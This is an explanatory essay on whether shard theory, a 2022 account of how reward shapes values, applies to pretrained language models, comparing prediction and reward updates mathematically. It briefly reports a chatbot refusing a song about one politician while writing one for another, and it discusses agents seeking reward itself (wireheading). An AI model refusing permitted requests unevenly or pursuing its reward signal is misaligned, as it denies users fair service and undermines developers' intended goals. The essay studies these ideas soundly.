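# Does shard theory, built for reinforcement learners, apply to pretrained language models?

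## What shard theory says, and how language models are trained

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system, whether a brain or an artificial neural network, comes to favour some things over others. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published it in September 2022 as a theory of human values. They argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than giving the learner a goal. In their account, as this happens repeatedly, the learner develops separate influences on its decisions, which they named shards, each active in its own kind of situation.

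Shard theory comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims suit the people who live with them. Humans are the only general intelligences known to develop human values, so Pope and Turner studied how humans do it and hoped the same mechanism would operate in AI agents that learn from reward. But the most widely used AI systems today are language models, which acquire most of their abilities by predicting text. How far the theory applies to them depends on which of its parts require reward.

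### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start from these assumptions:

1. The cortex starts out largely random. Genes fix the brain's overall layout, but learning sets most of the local wiring. The genome therefore cannot write "care about your friends" straight into the brain, because it has no way to specify where in a particular brain the concept of a friend will end up.
2. The brain learns by predicting its inputs. It guesses what it will sense or think next, compares the guess with what arrives, and adjusts. Machine learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, since the data supply the right answers and nobody has to label anything.
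3. The brain learns by reward. Hard-wired circuits release reward in response to simple signals such as sugar on the tongue, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before, so that they occur more readily in similar circumstances. Each such moment is a reinforcement event.

Some readers objected to the first assumption because twin studies find that many traits, including political attitudes, are heritable. Proponents of the theory replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, yet evolution presumably did not hard-code mathematics. Genes can change how well or how fast a brain region learns without supplying what it learns. This reply may not settle the dispute, but the dispute matters less for AI, because engineers fill a new network with random numbers before training starts.

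### The baby and the juice pouch

The theory's main worked example is a baby who comes to like juice. Pope and Turner offered it as detailed speculation about a mechanism, without experimental evidence.

Suppose the genes supply a circuit that releases reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. Moving more or less at random, the baby gets a pouch of apple juice to her mouth. The reward triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which computations a learning update strengthens or weakens. Among other computations, it strengthens a crude link between seeing the pouch and moving her arm. After enough repetitions, she reflexively reaches for any juice pouch in the middle of her visual field. She doesn't yet respond to juice she can't see, so a pouch behind her has no effect on her behavior.

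Meanwhile, by learning to predict her surroundings, the baby builds a world model, which is her learned understanding of how they work. Eventually it can represent juice that is within reach but out of sight. One day she happens to turn round, sees the pouch, reaches for it by reflex, and drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the reach, in a situation where her world model placed juice behind her. Next time, believing that juice is behind her makes her more likely to turn, so a reflex that depended on raw vision now draws on a concept.

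Planning develops through the same process. By learning to predict her own sensations, the baby has also learned what her movements cause. A computation such as "if this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it" leads to sugar more often than flailing does, so reinforcement strengthens it too. Once she has enough of these computations, she can compare several courses of action and take one that her world model predicts will lead to juice.

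None of this needs very sophisticated credit assignment. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, suggests that the brain might plausibly strengthen whatever has been running for the last thirty seconds and was not running just before. Such a rule would also strengthen many irrelevant twitches, but later rewards would not keep strengthening them as they would reaching, because twitches do not reliably precede sugar. Udell concedes that the theory has no good explanation for why older people get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no fresh penalty.

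Pope and Turner argue that the baby ends up favouring juice, rather than the firing of her reward circuit, because of the computations that were active before the circuit fired. The firing strengthened the computations that had led to the drink, which concerned a pouch, an arm and a room. None had the form "this will set off my sugar circuit, so do it", so credit assignment had no such computation to strengthen. Years later she might learn that an electrode could fire the circuit directly, which researchers call wireheading. Her world model may predict quite accurately that the electrode would produce a great deal of reward. It also predicts that she would drink less juice, so the influence that grew up around juice counts against the plan.

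Turner made the parallel argument for machines in 2022. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The computations running at those moments concern trash, so the robot becomes a trash-collector. It may later learn that the button alters its future behaviour, but its training has not made that fact influence its decisions.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replied that if the robot receives reward exactly when it bins trash, selecting for reward is equally selecting for binning trash. Turner also noted that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue fitness as such. These points show that selecting for reward doesn't necessarily produce reward-seekers, but Turner acknowledged that it could. If a learner was already thinking about reward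 when the reward came, the reward would strengthen that thought, and the learner could gradually come to care about reward itself. The conclusion about juice therefore assumes that thoughts about reward play little part in the learner's early decisions.

### Shards and bids

In the 2022 definition, a shard of value is the set of contextually activated computations that similar past reinforcement events produced. The juice shard includes the computations for reaching for a visible pouch, turning towards a hidden one and, later, planning how to get juice, because sugar reward produced them all. Pope and Turner call these components subshards. "Context" here means the signals that reach a computation from the rest of the brain, so thinking about juice can activate the juice shard even when there is no juice in the room.

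Shards can also concern more complex things than sugar, such as friendship. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice of the essay, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

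A person has many shards, and they can conflict. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back again, gets neither. Pope and Turner call the way these conflicts resolve "bidding". An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps lowers the probability of plans that won't. The size of this effect is the shard's bid. What the person does depends on how the bids from all the active shards combine, with no separate part of the mind choosing between them.

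Pope and Turner also claim that a shard is most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Udell describes people who swing between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. When they are away from alcohol, their other shards are stronger and favour staying away. At the bar, sights and smells activate the drinking shard, which then outweighs the others. This swing is what one should expect if a person's values consist of shards, but it would look like a malfunction if the person had a single fixed ranking of all possible outcomes, which economists call a utility function.

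The 2022 essay does not specify how similar two situations must be, or how to measure that similarity. It also gives no procedure for identifying a shard among a network's neurons. Even sympathetic readers asked at the time for a mathematical version that would yield specific predictions.

### The division of labour

In shard theory, an agent learns its world model from prediction and its values from reward. Learning to predict gives the baby the concept of juice and a good idea of where the juice is, but it doesn't give her a reason to go and get it, however accurate her predictions are.

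*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on why aligning future AI may be hard, gives an example of learning about an action without coming to want it. Someone with no social instincts watches a man stand in a queue and get ice cream at the end. The observer now knows that queueing is possible and what it leads to, but still has no wish to join the queue unless they already liked ice cream.

Turner applied the division to machines in an imagined training run, also from 2022, meant to produce an AI that values diamonds. Self-supervised learning on a large body of data first gives the system a concept of a diamond. Reward for approaching diamonds then links the concept to action, forming a diamond shard. Turner defines "world model" here as the predictive machinery and concepts that self-supervised learning provides. The example fits the division less neatly in one respect, because before receiving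 any reward the system also trains on recordings of humans moving about, some of them toward diamonds. It first approaches diamonds by imitating these humans, so some of its behaviour already comes from a source other than reward.

Pope and Turner's account of people leaves out imitation and cultural learning. This is a large omission for a theory of human values, since children pick up a great deal from the people around them, but it may be possible to fix it within the theory. Byrnes thinks people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire traces back to reward. For example, someone is more likely to try skateboarding if a friend they admire takes it up, and less likely if an acquaintance they despise does. Human imitation would then be another product of reward, and the division would stand, but the same argument does not work for language models.

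### Pretraining, base models and post-training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It uses a very large body of text, including novels, manuals, forum arguments and computer code. The model receives a passage and produces probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. The model writes nothing during pretraining, and its guesses don't affect what it reads next, so there is no conduct to score. Pretraining therefore fits the second assumption of the 2022 theory but not the third.

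Pretraining produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again. A base model given half a recipe writes the rest. If the passage is the opening of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model writes what the assistant would say next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a base model can therefore already serve as a rudimentary assistant.

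Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining. Developers usually start with more prediction training, using example dialogues that show the kind of answer they want. They then train on people's preferences between answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-reward ones more probable. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

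UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of lecture slides, summarises training as pretraining to predict text, then post-training that uses reinforcement learning to shape behaviour. On that summary, language models seem to fit Pope and Turner's scheme rather well, with a world model coming from pretraining and values from post-training.

The base model fits shard theory poorly because it already behaves before it receives any reward. In a human, a prediction and an action are different signals. A baby who can predict her mother's next word still needs motor commands to her own mouth to say it. A language model has a single output that serves as both. As Byrnes puts it, pretraining turns the observation that the next letter is "a" into the behaviour of outputting "a" in that context, with no reward involved and no wish to imitate. When a program runs a model that has learned how courteous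 letters end and how people answer insults on a hostile forum, the model will end a courteous letter courteously and answer an insult on that forum in kind.

These are dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain contexts. There are many of them, and different contexts bring out different ones, much as Pope and Turner expected of shards. But read literally, the 2022 definition excludes them all, because no reinforcement event produced them. It is also unclear whether they are values in any sense, since a tendency to continue angry text angrily is not obviously a preference for anger.

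Pretraining also changes the order of events. The baby learns from both prediction and reward from the start, and her concepts and likings develop together. A language model does almost all of its predictive learning first. When reward training begins, it already has a full set of concepts and habits, some of them learned from text about rewards and people who seek them. The argument about juice depended on which computations were running when the reward came, and in a language model pretraining has largely determined which ones those are.

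The theory's proponents were aware of the gap. Udell listed predictions about language models among the less confident ones. Turner thought language modelling was more likely than reinforcement learning to lead to advanced AI, but was more comfortable reasoning about reinforcement learning. In 2022, Turner wrote that if developers pretrained a language model and then put it through reinforcement learning, the learner would start from different computations. Turner had "not yet tried to analyze" the effect of this.

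## How the theory's proponents extended it to pretraining

Shard theory's proponents have extended it to language models in at least three ways and never settled on one. Suppose someone gives a base model the first half of a courteous letter to a landlord, and the model finishes it courteously. The three extensions differ on whether the model has a politeness shard and, if so, when it acquired one.

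In the *reward-on-top* version, shard theory does not apply to pretrained language models, because pretraining supplies only a world model and values come later, from reward. In the *values-from-prediction* version, learning to predict text can instil values by itself, so a model may acquire politeness during pretraining. The *functional* version defines a shard by what it does inside a network, regardless of how the network was trained, so whether the theory applies depends on what researchers find inside pretrained models.

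### A little reward on top of prediction

Pope gave the clearest statement of reward-on-top in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. Pope said that brains and language models both get most of their cognition from predicting their inputs, and that "a little bit of RL [reinforcement learning] on top" then directs it. This division of labour is almost the same as in the 2022 version, except that language models predict text instead of sights and sounds.

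Pope's case for treating brains and language models alike rests partly on brain recordings. Researchers recorded activity in the language areas of people's brains while the people processed text, then ran the same text through language models. A linear formula could predict the recordings much better from a trained model's internal activity than from an untrained model's. The formula was more accurate when the model had learned to predict several tokens ahead, which is presumably closer to what the brain does. This is decent evidence that prediction leads both to represent language in similar ways, but not about what either comes to favour.

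Pope also argued that training data largely determine how a network generalises. Filan pointed out that people and language models should then turn out quite different, since they learn from different data. Pope partly agreed, but replied that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people despite very different sensory data. However, blind and sighted people share a language and presumably most of their reward circuitry, so we can't tell from this example which of these keeps their values alike.

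On this version, the base model can write courteous letters without favouring courtesy. A politeness shard starts to form in post-training, when the developer first rewards courteous answers. The base model and the trained model might write the same letter to the landlord, but they should differ in other situations. For example, the trained model might stay courteous with an abusive customer when the base model would have replied abusively.

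Pope cited research that illustrates this gap between having a concept and acting on it. A pretrained model can contain a concept of whether one sentence logically implies another. If researchers then train it to classify pairs of sentences by that relation, it may instead rely on how many words the sentences share, a shortcut that works on the training examples but fails on others. A fairly small amount of later training can therefore settle which of many available concepts the model uses, and the choice depends on the examples in that training. This training used labelled examples, though, so the result doesn't show that reward in particular is needed.

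A more serious difficulty comes from Pope's own description of reinforcement learning. In theory, Pope said, applying it to a pretrained model is equivalent to sampling from that model on the condition that the output gets high reward. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{high reward}) = \frac{P(\text{text}) \times P(\text{high reward} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{high reward})}$$

Here P(text) is the probability that the base model already assigns. Suppose the base model answers complaints politely 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of polite answers and 10% of rude ones. About 93% of the approved answers will be polite (0.54 out of 0.58). Reward has made the model much more polite, but only by selecting among answers it could already write. If the base model never wrote a polite answer, reward could not select one. To the extent that this picture is right, much of what is attributed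 to reward under reward-on-top was already present in the base model.

The reward-on-top version, in which values start with post-training, doesn't explain the base model's behavior. In the same interview, Pope counted the strongly contextual "values of current language models" as a success for the view that values are contextual. But base models already behave differently in different contexts, so this version can't account for all of that evidence.

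Pope also recognised that brains receive reward throughout life, while language models usually receive it only after pretraining, so he welcomed a method that mixes preference signals into pretraining. The most direct tests of the version in which reward forms values on top of pretraining train the same base model with different rewards. If this version is right, the reward should largely determine what the model comes to favour, while pretraining limits which concepts are available.

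### Values learned by prediction

Pope also distinguished two ways in which people have values. The first is in how they rank options, as when they judge which of two plans is better. The second is in which options come to mind. When asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters rescuing her. An explosion would also get her out, but hardly anyone thinks of that. Pope described this as a prior over a person's generative model, meaning that the plans people spontaneously produce already lean towards outcomes they would approve of.

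People's sense of what would be appropriate can make their predictions worse. Pope's example is a population of beetles in which experimenters punish groups that breed too quickly. People tend to guess that the beetles will evolve to restrain themselves nobly, which Pope says is wrong. If Pope is right about such cases, the boundary between world model and values is already blurred in humans.

A base model is largely a generative prior, since it assigns probabilities to continuations. If a mind's spontaneous output can express values, then a courteous ending to a letter is at least a candidate for such an expression. The model does less ranking. It can write a judgment about which of two letters is better if the prompt asks for one, but the sampling process doesn't require it to use such a judgment while writing. Pope said that shards could play a part in either generating or ranking, but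 declined to say whether one shard could do both, because there was no evidence to decide the question.

Filan objected that much of what comes to mind reflects habit or convenience and has little to do with values. Pope answered that people distinguish their values partly by social approval and partly by what they endorse on reflection. Someone may want to remain a good person without particularly wanting to remain better at Python than at JavaScript. It's hard to apply either test to a base model. The model will finish a spiteful letter spitefully, and pretraining doesn't mark that tendency or any other as the one to keep.

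Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, made a fuller case for prediction in 2023. Millidge agreed with much of shard theory but argued that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn from their culture much as a language model learns from text. In this account, parents and peers constantly talk about right and wrong, so concepts of value become prominent in a child's world model, where concepts that occur together in speech end up close together. Reward then makes some of these concepts attractive, and the attraction spreads to nearby concepts.

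Millidge uses this to explain why people's views on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate. If someone likes X and often hears X and Y mentioned together, their concept of Y moves closer to their concept of X, and they start to like Y too without being rewarded for it.

Millidge saw a similar effect in ChatGPT, which at the time would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. Millidge doubted that OpenAI had trained it on that comparison, and suspected that the effect of other feedback had spread through a general political association. This was a guess, because the training data were confidential.

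In this part of Millidge's account, reward is still essential. Prediction supplies and arranges the concepts, but a concept isn't attractive until it is linked to something that already is. Millidge also describes a route that bypasses reward. People with plenty of food and shelter get few strong signals from their basic drives, yet they still have to decide what to do. They can use their predictive model to work out what one *should* do in the situation, and then do it. A language model can do something similar when prompted for the right thing to do.

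On the values-from-prediction version, the base model may have gradually acquired something like a value of politeness as pretraining made courteous endings likely in courteous letters, with no obvious starting date. But the same reasoning also gives it a value of spite. Pope accepted something close to this, saying that GPT models arguably have broader values than humans because they can act on almost any value given the right prompt. Millidge thought language models played along with whatever context they were in because they lacked a protected memory that could give them a consistent identity. If a change of prompt can replace politeness with spite, it may be better to say that the model can express many values than that it holds them all.

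This version drops the claim that prediction supplies beliefs while reward supplies values. It also loses the original explanation of why the baby comes to value juice rather than the many other things she learns to predict. The most direct way to test this version is to change the pretraining text and keep later training the same. If models that received identical rewards still favour different things, the pretraining text must have contributed more than neutral knowledge.

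### Defining a shard by what it does

The 2022 essay makes past reinforcement part of the definition of a shard, but other descriptions from the same group do not. Udell's *Shard Theory*, published a few weeks earlier, uses the word for contextually activated computations that steer behaviour. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* topic page uses nearly the same wording and describes reinforcement separately, as what makes a shard more likely to activate again. By 2023, Pope was calling shards "contextually-activated decision influences".

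Language models therefore didn't force the theory's proponents to adopt the looser wording. Reward also remains part of the theory as a whole, and Pope went on to say that shards reflect the rewards a person has received. But a definition that doesn't mention reward can apply to a base model, even if the people who used it were thinking of something else.

Pope had loosened the idea in another way while the theory was still in draft. A three-layer network might get reward for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. If each layer specialises in one task, and credit assignment changes only the layer responsible, each layer will develop its own values because rewards for the other tasks never affect it. Real networks don't divide so cleanly, and real credit assignment is noisy, so Pope imagined a continuous distribution of computations that implement values, with shards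 as its dense regions.

This makes the boundaries of a shard vague, which is probably realistic. The account still depends on reward, because reward gives each layer its values in the example. Applying it to pretraining would require showing that prediction makes parts of a network specialise in a similar way.

The 2022 definition may be too narrow even for animals. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats disliked and ran away from. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer. Reward had not taught them to approach it, since all their past experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope's explanation is that the rats had learned to predict where the salt was, and a hardwired circuit then made that part of their world model attractive.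 Pope didn't consider this very different from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the contextual influence on the rats' behaviour is hard to trace to past reinforcement for approaching the sprayer.

Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) offers a reading of the theory that fits the functional version fairly well. Millidge could see why reinforcement learning would produce cached behaviours, which a network performs without planning afresh, but found it less clear why these should split into separate, competing shards. Millidge's best guess was that the theory makes empirical claims about which representations form as large reinforcement learning models train. Researchers can look for the same kinds of representation in a base model.

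For the letter, they would look for a part of the model that activates in courteous contexts and makes courteous continuations more likely. They could then suppress that part and see whether the letter becomes brusque while remaining grammatical and on topic. If it does, the model has a politeness shard in the functional sense. Repeating the test on copies saved during pretraining would show roughly when the shard formed. If courtesy depends on the whole network rather than a separable part, there may be no shard.

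Experiments that locate and alter such parts test the functional definition. A positive result in a network trained entirely on reward, such as the maze-solving network that Turner's team studied, also fits the 2022 definition. A positive result in a base model would support only the functional definition, unless prediction can count as reinforcement.

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori instead tries to make the 2022 definition precise enough to use. Drori suggests recording the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights, then using them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each change from a few recurring patterns. Each pattern would count as a shard. Storing enough of these changes would take a lot of memory, and Drori had not yet run the experiment.

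Under this proposal a base model has no shards by definition. But Drori notes that many people expect reinforcement learning after pretraining only to strengthen or suppress a few existing circuits. If they're right, a politeness shard found this way could just be a circuit that pretraining built and reinforcement learning strengthened. The shard would then have formed in pretraining under the functional definition and in post-training under Drori's, though both definitions would refer to much the same circuit.

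The functional version, however, no longer explains where values come from. A commenter defending Udell's *Shard Theory* argued that the link to past reinforcement stops people from explaining any behaviour at all by inventing a shard. People will obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, presumably because reward strengthened deference in similar situations. The theory doesn't predict that they will become especially deferential around chihuahuas. With only a functional definition, if people did defer to chihuahuas, one could simply say they had a chihuahua-deference shard.

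### Which claims depend on reward

How much shard theory must change to cover pretraining depends on which of its claims one wants to keep. Lawrence Chan, writing as LawrenceC in December 2022, separated the theory into nine theses. Most of them involve reinforcement, but it plays a different role in each.

| Thesis | Role of reinforcement | Possible counterpart in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shards make up agents | Part of the definition | Contextual computations, if origin doesn't matter |
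| Shards care about concepts in the world model | Not needed to form the concepts | The concepts exist, but "caring" needs an account |
| Shards bid for plans | Shapes the bids | Influences on the next token |
| Agents don't generally aim at reward | The subject of the claim | Models needn't aim at accurate prediction |
| Goal-directed shards take over | Rivals lose out on reinforcement | None obvious, since the model doesn't choose its text |
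| Values depend on the course of training, but little on architecture | Chan states it mainly for reinforcement learning | The same question arises for prediction |
| Developers can shape values by planning rewards | The means of control | Planning the text instead |
| Unintended generalisation need not prevent alignment | An imperfect reward may still produce good values | Imperfect text might do so too |
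| The theory describes human values well | One of its assumptions about the brain | None, since this is about people |

The fourth row has the clearest counterpart. Pope says that GPT-4 doesn't have the goal of minimising its prediction error, although training adjusted it to do so. This argument has the same form as the one about reward, but doesn't rely on reward.

The claim about the course of training can also be tested in models trained without reward. Chan cites experiments in which copies of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently after fine-tuning with different random seeds and data orders. Chan is less sure that architecture makes little difference. In one comparison of small networks that learned a form of addition, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) used three to five frequencies, while a simpler network used up to fifty.

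Leon Lang divided the theory's claims into those that need the concept of a shard and those that don't. This turns out to be a different division from the one between claims that need reward and claims that don't. "Reward is not what the agent pursues" involves reward but no shards. Lang's account of how shards combine involves shards, but its central formula doesn't involve reward. Each active shard adds something to the score of each possible action, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities:

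$$P(a \mid c)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_i b_i(a,c)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\sum_i b_i(a',c)\right)}$$

Here *c* is the context, *a* is an action, and *bᵢ(a,c)* is shard *i*'s bid for that action. For a language model, the actions are tokens. If a politeness computation adds 2 to the score of a courteous token and leaves a rude one unchanged, it multiplies the odds of the courteous token against the rude one by about 7.4. If another computation subtracts 1 from the courteous token's score, together they multiply the odds by about 2.7.

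Language models already convert scores into probabilities in this way. It is uncertain whether the scores come from largely independent computations that are inactive most of the time. Lang didn't know whether they do in reinforcement learners, and thought researchers should look inside networks to find out. They could do the same in a base model without deciding whether prediction counts as reward.

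Jacy Reese Anthis made a broader distinction between the theory and the research question it tries to answer, which is how human brains keep people aligned with their values and what AI developers can learn from that. Only the theory's answer presupposes reward. Anthis suggested that "value" could replace "shard" in the 2022 essay with little loss of meaning, and that proponents were developing a language more than a theory. Turner accepted that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, but maintained that it made some informal predictions. The language is easy to use for base models, but the claims about how their dispositions formed are harder to justify.

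*Shard Theory* contains the start of an argument that would keep the stricter definition. Udell treats supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs don't affect what it observes next. Pretraining fits that description, with the next token in the text as the known answer. If an update towards that token has the same effect as a reward, the base model could have had a politeness shard since pretraining, even under the 2022 definition.

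## Whether a prediction update can do the work of a reward

If Udell's comparison holds, a prediction update, meaning one pretraining step that raises the probability of the token found in the text, counts as reinforcement. The argument for this is partly mathematical, because pretraining and reinforcement learning change the weights by nearly the same formula.

### The two updates compared

Write π(a | s) for the probability that a model gives to token *a* after passage *s*, and θ for the model's weights. In pretraining, the text supplies the next token, *x*. The training program moves the weights in the direction that raises the log probability of *x* fastest, which is the prediction gradient:

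$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$$

In reinforcement learning, the model picks a token according to its own probabilities and receives a reward, r(a), for the one it picked. Averaging over the tokens it might pick gives the policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

In the simplest case, the model writes a single token, and the reward depends only on that token and the passage before it.

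Suppose a model has reached the words "thank you for your" in the letter to the landlord, and only three tokens can come next: "time" with probability 0.7, "help" with 0.2 and "patience" with 0.1. The next token in the text is "patience". The prediction update pushes the score, or logit, of "patience" up by one minus its probability and each of the other logits down by that token's probability.

Now suppose the model itself picks the token and gets a reward of 1 for "patience" and 0 for anything else. It picks "patience" one time in ten, and the logits then change exactly as they did in the prediction update; otherwise they don't change. The average change therefore has the same direction as the prediction update but a tenth of the size.

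| | "time" | "help" | "patience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from the prediction update | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Average push from the reward | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Probability after the prediction update | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Probability after the average reward update | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The last two rows assume that training adds the whole push to the logits. Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes weights that affect many other contexts.

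*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) writes both updates in this form. It calls the word the model picks a "surrogate target", because a rewarded word changes the network as if it had been the next word in the text.

The comparison also works in the other direction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, showed that the prediction gradient equals a policy gradient with a particular reward:

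$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi_\theta(x \mid s) & \text{if } a = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, "patience" would earn a reward of 10, which exactly offsets the model picking it only one time in ten. If the model gave "patience" one chance in a million, the reward would be a million. Training on prediction can therefore teach a model something it would almost never do by itself, whereas an ordinary reward can reinforce a behavior only after the model has produced it.

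### How much the size of the update matters

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, found the same inverse probability when developers train a model on example answers. They proposed cancelling it by multiplying each update by the model's probability of the given token. In the letter, this would shrink the push on "patience" from 0.9 to 0.09, the same as the average push from the reward. The model would still learn from given text, so comparing training with and without the multiplication isolates the effect of the update's size.

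Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, using tasks that varied in how familiar they were to pretrained models. The least familiar were puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Before training, the models gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B got 35.2% of answers exactly right after ordinary prediction training, compared with 0% after the scaled-down version. Three other models got only 0.6% to 1.3% right with ordinary training and none with the scaled-down version.

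On mathematics, where the models already gave the correct tokens a probability of around 0.8, the result reversed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.8% on five tests after scaled-down training and 17.0% after ordinary training. On medical questions, where the starting probability was about 0.5, the choice of training made little difference. So reward-sized updates seem good at refining what a model mostly does already and very bad at teaching it something new. All these models were pretrained, and a network with random weights should start with even lower probabilities for the correct tokens.

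Ranzato and colleagues tried to train networks to summarise, translate and caption by rewarding whole sentences. Reward alone never got a randomly initialised network to converge in a reasonable time, because a network that starts out choosing at random from about 10,000 words at each step almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding. They had to train the networks on prediction first.

The size of the update also affects how much early habits matter. A reward strengthens frequent behaviour more often, so an early habit can persist. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three possible actions. When the best action started at a probability of 0.05 and another at 0.01, training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards a worse action and took more than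 7,000 steps to get away from it.

Prediction updates work against such head starts, because they push hardest toward text that the model gave a low probability. So shard theory's claim that values depend heavily on the course of training should hold less strongly for pretraining than for training on reward, though the order of the text could still matter.

Prediction and reward also lead to different end points. Suppose that 60% of the replies to complaints in the training text are courteous and 40% are rude, and nothing earlier in the passage indicates which is coming. The average prediction push on each kind of reply is its frequency in the text minus the model's probability for it, so the average push reaches zero when the model writes courteous replies 60% of the time. If the model instead got a reward of 1 whenever its reply matched the text, courteous replies would get more reward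 on average, and training would keep favouring them until the model wrote almost nothing else.

In this example, prediction trains the model to give each kind of reply about as often as it appears in similar text, while reward trains it to favour one kind. This makes it harder to call what pretraining produces a value. But most passages contain clues about which kind of reply will follow. If the complaint is on the website of a very polite hotel, nearly all the replies in similar text may be courteous, and prediction will make the model courteous there almost as consistently as reward would.

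### Learning from other people's actions

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) interprets the same mathematics differently. Many reinforcement learning methods replace the reward with an "advantage", which measures how much better an action is than the average action in that situation. The paper treats training on text as a policy gradient in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and the advantage is always 1. Training on the word "patience", which somebody else wrote, therefore changes the model as if the model had written it and done better than average.

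On either reading, credit assignment carries over to pretraining. The training program traces how each weight affected the probability of a token in the same way whether the token came from a person or from the model. If a computation that responds to courteous phrasing was making "patience" more probable, the update strengthens it, even if other computations outweighed it and the model would have written "time". Repeated updates on many courteous letters could build the kind of contextually activated computation that Pope and Turner describe.

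However, the baby had to reach for the pouch before reward could strengthen reaching, whereas pretraining can give a base model the habits of a surgeon, a con artist and a medieval monk without the model first acting like any of them.

The baby's liking for juice also led her to seek more juice, and getting it reinforced the liking. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so a disposition can't lead the model to text that would strengthen it.

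Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a practical problem with this arrangement. The network learns only from passages that people wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own words, and its mistakes can accumulate. An earlier method fed the network some of its own words during training, but the target still came from the original text, whatever the network had written. If the text was "I took a long walk" and the network had written "I took a walk", the target for the next word was still "walk", so training pushed it towards "I took a walk walk".

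Ranzato and colleagues trained a network to predict text, then gradually moved to rewarding sentences it wrote itself. Its score on summarising news rose from 13.0 to 16.2. This suggests that a network can learn something from its own actions that it can't learn from people's, although some of the gain came from rewarding the same measure they used in the test.

Rewards can also strengthen an action because of what it leads to. When a model writes many tokens before the reward arrives, the reward strengthens the early ones along with the last, as the taste of juice strengthened the baby's turn as well as her reach. Pretraining strengthens "patience" because a person wrote it there, and the landlord's reaction doesn't affect the update. The mathematical equivalence between prediction and reward holds for single tokens, so it doesn't link an action to its later consequences.

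The text also can't mark anything as a mistake. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined several methods that give some tokens more weight than others, and showed that they can strengthen or weaken the push towards the given token but can't reverse it. The paper also noted that an improbable token may be valuable new information or an error, and that ordinary training pushes hard towards it in both cases. A negative reward can discourage a spiteful reply that the model has written, whereas pretraining on a spiteful reply makes it more probable in that context.

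Developers can turn next-token prediction into reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads a passage and writes several lines of reasoning, each ending with a guess about what comes next. A guess that matches the text receives a reward of 1, which strengthens the reasoning that led to it. The model acts first and the training program then scores the result, although the passages still come from a fixed collection. This comes much closer than ordinary pretraining to what the 2022 definition requires.

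### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, objects in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, which has no counterpart in people. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes traced this to a difference in design. Brains keep expectations and desires separate, so a person can fully expect rain without wanting it. A pretrained model's code doesn't distinguish between expecting the next token to be "a" and wanting it to be "a", so any such distinction would have to emerge during training.

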